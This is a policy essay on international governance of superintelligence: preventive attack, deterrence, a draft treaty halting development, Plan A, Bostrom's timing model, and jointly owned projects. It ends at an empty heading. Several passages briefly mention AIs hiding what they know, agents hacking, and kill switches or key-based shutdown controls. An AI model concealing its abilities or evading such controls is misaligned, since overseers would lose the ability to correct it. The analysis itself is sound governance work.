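Preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later, is the most extreme form of escalation. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, describes the conditions that make such a war more likely. According to a passage from the RAND version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

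Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that an American project will permanently subordinate China, and think an attack has a 40% chance of preventing this. Attacking would then lower the risk of subordination by 20 percentage points. If they consider nuclear war as bad as subordination, they should attack only if the chance of causing one is below 20%. If the two estimates were 90% and 80%, they should accept a chance of nuclear war of up to 72%. The more confident a government is that it is in danger and that an attack would work, the greater the risk of nuclear war it could rationally accept.

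Several analysts think no government will be that certain. Delaney doubts that even a superintelligence could disable every nuclear missile, and a country left with dozens would not be at anyone's mercy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would look like the last chance to act. Early on, an attacker would also have too little evidence to justify a war, and if it waited for proof, the leader's AI might already be good enough to defend the project. A state with a strong AI industry has less drastic options too, such as stealing the model or copying it a few months later. Russia has no such industry, and Delaney, Hendrycks and Khoja all think it might have more reason to attack than China.

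Mazarr's argument depends on his forecast that progress will be slow and uneven. If recursive self-improvement could turn a four-month lead into an overwhelming advantage within a year, rivals would have a last chance to act, and their leaders might recognize it in advance. He accepts that what leaders believe matters as much as the facts. For now, they seem fairly calm. He reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, which fits Beijing's willingness to turn away American chips.

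Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Putting each at 80% would raise it to 51%.

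Whether this outcome is desirable is a separate question. Someone who thinks researchers have almost no hope of aligning a superintelligence without a long delay might accept a few attacks on data centres to gain that time, but someone more optimistic about alignment, or more afraid of nuclear winter, would not.

### Deterrence as a route to agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a way to reach an agreement. Rivals who distrust each other won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and being able to sabotage a cheat's project would let them stop it. Fear of sabotage would also give a government a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that its data centres were harmless. Delaney agrees that a standoff could last only with good verification, because without it each side would be tempted to pull ahead in secret before the other did.

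Abecassis found that this plan is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat. It could avoid this by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but the other government would probably call that blackmail and resist.

RAND's analysts have moved in the other direction, towards making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr would combine promises of restraint with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and data centres that are harder to find and destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. A country that can withstand an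 attack has less reason to attack its rival. But the same defences would take away China's means of stopping an American project, and hiding data centres would make it hard to reassure Beijing. Resilience is the better policy if progress is gradual. If one side could leap ahead, resilience would remove the main check on that side, and its rival would have to rely on its promises of restraint.

Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments can see a chip factory far more easily than they can judge how much research an AI is doing. They would also have years to respond, though this approach would delay the benefits of more advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Abecassis's institute, had made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023. He called for an international ban on frontier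 AI development, with participating countries willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

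## The view that development should stop by international agreement

Yudkowsky wanted a ban because he does not think anyone would win the race. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its makers. If they are right, no state could gain the exclusive advantage that Aschenbrenner wants to secure and Hendrycks wants to deter states from seeking, because even the first state to build a superintelligence could not control it. Even a completely selfish government should then want to stop, provided that its rivals stopped too.

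### Why a selfish state might stop

An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument reaches. Suppose a government values its present position at 50, sole control of a superintelligence at 100, life under a rival's control at 10, and extinction at 0. Let *c* be the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. If two states race, each is equally likely to finish first. One state's expected payoffs are then:

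| What the two states do | c = 0.3 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival stops | 30 | 90 |
| Both race | 16.5 | 49.5 |
| It stops, the rival races | 3 | 9 |

When *c* is 0.3, a state that trusts its rival to stop gains nothing by cheating, even if it is certain to finish first. But it should race if its rival races (16.5 against 3), so it needs an agreement before it can stop. When *c* is 0.9, both states do very slightly better if both stop, but each would gain a lot by cheating. With these numbers, a state gains by cheating only once *c* passes 0.5.

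The claim that stopping serves even selfish states therefore depends on deep pessimism about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give some reasons for that pessimism. A model's goals come from a training process that sets as many as trillions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the goals are. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, and with a superintelligence they might not get a second try. The hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 is consistent with these concerns, though those agents were far from superintelligent.

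Many experts are worried but less pessimistic. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and at those odds a selfish state would be tempted to cheat. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop. That is a good argument about what governments owe their citizens, but it does not show that states would keep to an agreement without outside enforcement.

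### Who would have to join

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, with articles modelled on agreements about nuclear and chemical weapons. The treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The United States and China would have to join because most of the leading developers are there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the United States and China, partly because states outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's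 AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. It sets these limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
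- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Developers may give models that existed before the agreement up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Many developers have already trained models with more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using all of them, so ChatGPT would still work but would stop getting much better. The agency running the agreement could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

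To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. This threshold is nearly fifty times stricter than the one in the American rule of November 2026 on computing for Chinese companies. A small undeclared cluster would be a poor way to cheat, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴.

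Governments would have 120 days to find and register the chips. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them over the internet. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the agreement's governing council could cap how many chips the world produces each year.

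### The ban on research

A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week without asking permission. Progress can also be sudden, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

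The draft would also restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would class each kind of work as monitored or prohibited, and members would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it.

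They think the ban is feasible because few people can do this work, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and someone doing research on paper is harder to detect than a data centre. The ban would probably slow progress a great deal without stopping it. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 20%, the four years would become about 25.

AI models have since become a bigger problem for the draft. Scher and colleagues were willing to leave existing models running because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much to advance AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that this has changed. If models already in use can find better training methods, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask them to do, as well as what people train. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting would make extra, more invasive controls necessary.

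### Inspectors, sanctions and force

A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the chip registers and the list of approved methods, and coordinate inspections. Its director-general could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, and each would have a veto.

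Those vetoes weaken the inspections. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the council ordered the inspection by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking an inspection would itself be suspicious, and both governments could still rely on their spies and any whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

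A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then call for sanctions or make the member give up chips. If there was credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was working towards a superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

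This resembles the sabotage in MAIM, but the trigger is much clearer, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a definite threshold for a training run, whereas nobody can say exactly when an intelligence recursion begins. Enforcement by force looks feasible against a small state, and Scher and colleagues point to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. It looks much less feasible against the United States or China, because a nuclear power that has broken a treaty's main promise is unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

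Enforcement also concentrates power. The two council members would know where the world's AI chips are, decide which research is legal, and interview former researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This reply is strong while the ban lasts, but the council can amend the agreement without any other member's consent, so the United States and China could lawfully lift the ban for themselves and keep it for everyone else. Requiring a wider vote before anyone resumed development would prevent this, but it would also make the agreement less attractive to the two governments that have to sign it.

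### When development could resume

The agreement has no end date, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait to lift it until alignment researchers have had years of success on the problems they set themselves and experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a single project that the whole world could monitor.

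A state could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or destroy its larger chip clusters. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so this clause would also need to be backed by force.

Scher and colleagues accepted that governments were not ready for any of this in 2025. They outlined a gradual route, starting with joint declarations and secure communication lines between officials. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 would fit its early stages.

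### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a less drastic proposal, Plan A. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it as a detailed story about the next fourteen years. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the project.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving under joint supervision until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. The two countries then pause development and resume it in 2040. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

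| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Where progress stops | Near the level of AI when the agreement starts | At the level of top human experts |
| Research on better AI methods | Banned or monitored | Almost all of it public |
| Number of AI chips | The council may cap production | Keeps growing |
| Who does most of the alignment research | People | AIs |
| When development resumes | Once it is safe, perhaps after decades | 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

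Plan A is slow only compared with a race. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

The two plans differ most over whether to build AIs as good as the best human researchers. Under Plan A, vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment during the pause. Scher and colleagues call relying on them an irresponsible gamble, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous and may hide what it knows, while a safer, weaker one may not be able to solve it. They would also rather stop before AI can automate its own development, because after that a cheater would need only to run a model, not train one. Plan A's supporters can answer that a few thousand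 human researchers might make little progress in decades, and that the agreement might collapse first.

The plans also treat new ideas in opposite ways. Plan A would publish nearly all AI research while keeping the trained models themselves secure. A company that found a better method would have to share it at once, so it would gain little from looking for one. Publication would also let outside scientists check whether a model was safe without relying on the company that built it. Plan A very roughly estimates that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this policy, compared with 14% if researchers lived in sealed data centres. It accepts the leak because it is more concerned about bad regulation than about secret projects. The danger is that somebody publishes a method good enough to work on unmonitored chips.

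The growing number of chips creates another danger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal broke down, the race would restart with far more hardware and go much faster than if there had been no deal. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. As it grew, each side would have less time to respond to cheating. Forethought adds that this matters a lot to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress slow, but little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely. Plan A's safeguard is to put each side's newest computers where the other can destroy them, which makes the plan partly a form of deterrence.

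Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A is also meant to divide power among more companies and countries. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted this, arguing that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a deal with China would not leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would make the deal easier to enforce, but it would also make exclusive control by a state more likely.

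### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If a superintelligence could cure both, a five-year pause could result in up to 310 million preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

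His simplest model asks whether people should launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

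If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch superintelligence depends on the initial risk and how fast safety research lowers it. Suppose that a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that people otherwise die at the rates he assumes. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is now, because people would die of other causes faster than the risk fell. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is about 31 years. The model can therefore support a halt lasting decades, but only for someone almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky.

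Bostrom then adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, as does a dislike of gambling with one's life, while expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. On his account, people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable.

His most important addition is that safety research may speed up once developers have the finished system to study. He assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In most of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If tests are available, developers should launch early when the system keeps passing and wait when it keeps failing. His pause comes at roughly the same point as Plan A's but is usually shorter. His approach conflicts with the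 draft agreement because Scher and colleagues do not think a system that capable would be safe to study.

The model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. It uses the same 2.5% yearly chance of death for everyone, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the real number. At the real death rate, in the example with a 10% yearly improvement, it would be worth waiting until the risk fell to about 6%, not 19%. A five-year pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by about four percentage points.

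Bostrom also counts only people alive now. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The 2026 model doesn't include rival developers either. A developer can pause for a year after reaching AGI only if nobody else is about to overtake it, so even Bostrom's short pause would need either a long lead or an agreement.

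### The public campaign and the Sanders-Casar bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Scher and colleagues offered their draft as one way to implement such a ban.

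Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor traits are the most disputed part, as the article's title suggests. A ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late, but one that starts early enough may cover products people already use. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

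The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause and a full ban in a Senate speech in early December. Either law would bind only developers within reach of American courts, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up with those developers in about six months.

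## The view that superintelligence should be jointly built or jointly owned

Some writers want governments to have superintelligence, but to make sure beforehand that none can control it alone. Under a ban, by contrast, every government would give it up, at least for a time. Some propose a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre near Geneva. Others propose an organisation like Intelsat, through which a group of countries built the first global network of communications satellites. Another proposal would leave the work to companies and let people worldwide buy shares in them.

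### A laboratory modelled on CERN

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted a well-funded international project that would bring together many kinds of scientist and share its results worldwide. People have since used the phrase for different proposals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a body that lends computing power to any large research project, one that works on public goods such as clean energy, and one that studies only how to understand and control AI. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos called on scientists to organise their own response in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026).

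Laboratories of these kinds could do useful work, but they would not stop a state or firm from building a superintelligence for itself. To do that, a laboratory would have to train the most capable models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) explains why CERN looked like a good precedent. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so governments pooled their money. Writing in 2024, Belfield expected AI to go the same way. He thought a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, and that it would need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. But companies are still paying for the leading models in 2026, so cost has not yet forced anyone to share.

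CERN is also a poor model for security. Rival states can work together there because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of the Higgs boson, whereas a stolen AI model might help run a cyberattack. Belfield concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers an American-led partnership with allies and companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. Countries joined that programme in three tiers, and those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. In an AI version, Washington would probably consult its allies but make the decisions itself.

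Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, but he gives a plausible reason to think allies would make the project more peaceful. A president who planned a surprise attack with advanced AI would have to persuade several other governments to keep it secret. The project would also have to write risk assessments for its own members, and could show edited copies to Beijing.

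Allies who are only consulted have no real threat except leaving. That threat is strong while the project still needs their money, chips and engineers, but once the model works, the United States would keep it even if the allies left.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI with the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, and predicts some of the same obstacles. It argues that joint research on safety is more promising, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible joint safety project that would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing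 power, and would study companies' models by agreement with them. Such a project could make accidents less likely, but it might also make exclusive use easier, since a state that learned from it how to keep a superintelligence obedient could then build one alone.

### An organisation modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat is a closer precedent because its members shared a technology with commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how quickly it formed. President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961, partly because it was losing the space race. The United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries in August 1964. Intelsat's first satellite launched eight months later, and by 1969 the network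 reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Members put in capital and voted in proportion to their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also had to win over at least some European members. If members could not agree within 60 days on a matter such as a budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

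The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a project can move fast by starting with a few allies and leaving the hardest questions for later. That worked for satellites, which improved over decades. In a fast takeoff, the members might make every important decision under the interim terms, so votes promised for later would have little effect.

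MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. In his view, most of the benefit depends on two conditions:

- The project must have a monopoly on developing AGI, whether by law or in practice.
- It must limit the ability of the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

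A project with no close rival could stop for a few months in the middle of a takeoff and could put off the most dangerous military uses. MacAskill wants a coalition of democracies because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and because most democratic leaders do not want to be dictators. Suppose that one leader in ten does. A project under one leader then has a 10% chance of being run by someone who wants to be a dictator, but the chance that at least five out of nine independent leaders want this is only about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the nine have equal votes, which they would not have under MacAskill's proposal.

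There would be nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their part in making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that China will join later. Ownership would look like this:

- The United States would have 52%.
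- The other eight founders would have 15% between them.
- All countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Each member's voting power would depend on its investment. Most questions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions, such as what principles to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

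This check has a gap because shares owned by companies and individuals would carry no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only check left would be a requirement that the other founders agree, which MacAskill's summary includes but his draft treaty omits.

He adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the trained model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require at least six of them. This would help against theft, but less so once the model was in use, because a data centre has to unlock a model to run it, and half the data centres would be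 on American soil.

Members would need the project's permission to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A non-member would be in good standing if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It could buy cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect its share of the 10%. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

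Kenya's free share would be roughly 0.06% of the project. China could buy a minority stake, give up training advanced models, or go without the trade. MacAskill lists China's likely absence as one drawback because it could lead to racing or conflict.

The United States would also have to want a joint project. MacAskill points out that allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, when no European country could build a rival satellite system. American developers now depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Allies could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold equipment or start their own project. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. The United States would also be less willing to share if it believed this.

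The project would fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to stay well ahead of everyone else. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner because he wants a developer that can stop and start when it needs to. Scher and colleagues would not want anyone to build such a system at all.

### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and accept investors from anywhere, while their home government sets the rules. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo" with improvements, and it needs no new international organisation. The government could ban an unsafe product or halt development until a company met its standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

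In his main example, a single firm called AGI Corp is listed on the American stock market. The government helps it to a large lead with subsidies, for instance, or by limiting its competitors' access to chips. It may also let AGI Corp buy those competitors. There are three classes of share, each with the same claim on profits:

- Class A shares have one vote, and anyone in the world can buy them.
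- Class B shares have 10 votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy them.
- Class C shares have 1,000 votes, come with the same restriction, and might go to the founders and other key parties.

Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration, and he wants both profits and votes to be widely spread. But the numbers make it hard to spread votes widely. If 94% of the shares were class A, 5% class B and 1% class C, the owners of the class C shares would cast 87% of the votes.

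Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could also invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country. China could therefore own up to a fifth of the leading American AI company. Bostrom hopes that rivals with a stake would feel less need to race against the company or sabotage it.

Foreigners would invest only if they believed that Washington would let them keep their shares. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a tempting target for seizure because it might make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for taking their jobs. American arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts, which an AI company could not do as easily. He suggests combining several defences. Leaders could make public promises and write them into treaties, and the company could keep some of its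 data centres and intellectual property abroad. Rich and powerful Americans would also own shares, so they would lose money if the government took over.

His most unusual defence is a set of hardware keys. Several countries would each use a cryptographic key to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent, but five could not. A government that seized the company might therefore be left with chips that did not work. It might also be able to replace the chips or remove the locks, so the keys would protect investors best if the government needed results from the seizure quickly.

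Bostrom also argues that American law protects shareholders better than treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to cooperate on atomic research, and in 1944 to continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology it had helped to develop. The Fifth Amendment protects property by requiring due process and fair compensation, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

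One of Bostrom's own examples suggests that compensation might be worth little. The United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and took them less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. A foreign government that lost its shares in a superintelligence company might likewise be awarded money while the United States kept the superintelligence.

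### One company or many

Bostrom does not say whether one company or several should lead. Having several would be closer to present conditions and would keep prices down. Investors could also buy shares in all of them in case one eventually won. But if one company refused to sell something harmful, another might sell it instead, and none of them could safely pause for long.

A single company with a large lead would have time to test its safeguards. The government could create such a company by licensing only one or by forcing the others to merge with it. This would bring back much of the danger that wide ownership is supposed to reduce, because whoever controlled the company would have no domestic competitor. However the shares are distributed, the choice between one company and several depends on whether accidents or abuse of power seem the greater threat.

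### Whether share ownership is fairer than a national project

Bostrom argues that companies may be more representative than governments for AGI, though governments usually seem more representative. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8%. He measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

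If a fraction *p* of the world's people own something in equal shares and nobody else owns any, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a national project owned equally by its population would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 for wealth in general. By this measure, stock ownership is less unequal than ownership of a US national project would be.

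The same method gives results for other arrangements. The Forethought figure in this table is based on each country dividing its share of the profits equally among its citizens. The figure is at the lower end of its range if the 23% on sale ends up spread evenly among people outside the founding countries, and at the upper end if a tiny group buys it all.

| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
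|---|---|
| One American in a hundred, in equal shares | More than 0.99 |
| All Americans, in equal shares | 0.96 |
| The world's shareholders, as they own stocks today | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| The countries in Forethought's proposal | About 0.6 to 0.85 |

In his figure for a national project, Bostrom assumes that every American would have an equal say, an assumption he calls optimistic. During the Second World War, even Vice President Truman did not know about the Manhattan Project. If an AGI project answered to only a few officials, the first row of the table would be more accurate than the second.

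But the figure for shareholders also overstates how many people would have a say, because it counts those who receive the profits, not those who control the company. Most people who own stocks through a pension or an index fund leave the voting to a manager. Three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, which is a bit generous, since savers can move their money but cannot vote on who runs BlackRock. Special share classes would concentrate control further. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, for example, public shareholders would have almost no control.

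A Kenyan farmer with no savings would own nothing under either a national project or Bostrom's plan. Bostrom answers that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to buy them, and that taxes on the profits would benefit many more. But most of the tax on the company itself would go to its home country, which he accepts is a reason for other countries to prefer something like Intelsat. The Gini comparison is a good reason not to call nationalisation fair, but it doesn't show that shareholding is fairer than an international project. Forethought's proposal does better than Bostrom's by the same measure.

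### Why Bostrom doubts a joint public project

Bostrom agrees that a jointly run project could be more equitable and might suit other great powers better, but he has doubts, mostly practical ones. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty and raise huge sums of public money, which could take years, and existing AI companies would resist a project designed to overtake them. Once the project was running, an international civil service might not keep up with private laboratories. Intelsat was set up quickly, but in 1964 the United States had a long lead and faced no powerful satellite companies abroad.

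Belfield also worries about espionage. A project with staff from all over the world, some of them under diplomatic protection, would find it very hard to keep its methods secret until they were safe to release. Restricting it to allies would help only partly. Klaus Fuchs, he notes, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, and he was a British citizen. Secure government laboratories make their staff work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel to conferences. Such rules would slow research and drive some people away. A company facing the same spies would need much the same rules, so the objection also applies to Bostrom's proposal, especially if the company put data centres in several countries.

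A joint project would also have competitors unless governments banned them. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but a second superintelligence would be far more serious. For a joint project to be the only one, the states capable of building superintelligence would have to stop their own work and shut down their companies' projects. Bostrom sees little political will for this, and adds that if it ever appeared, governments might be able to agree on a single company instead. That may be too hopeful because, as Bostrom concedes, a government could more easily justify closing a national project to join an equal partnership than to buy shares in an American firm.

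### What a stake would change for China

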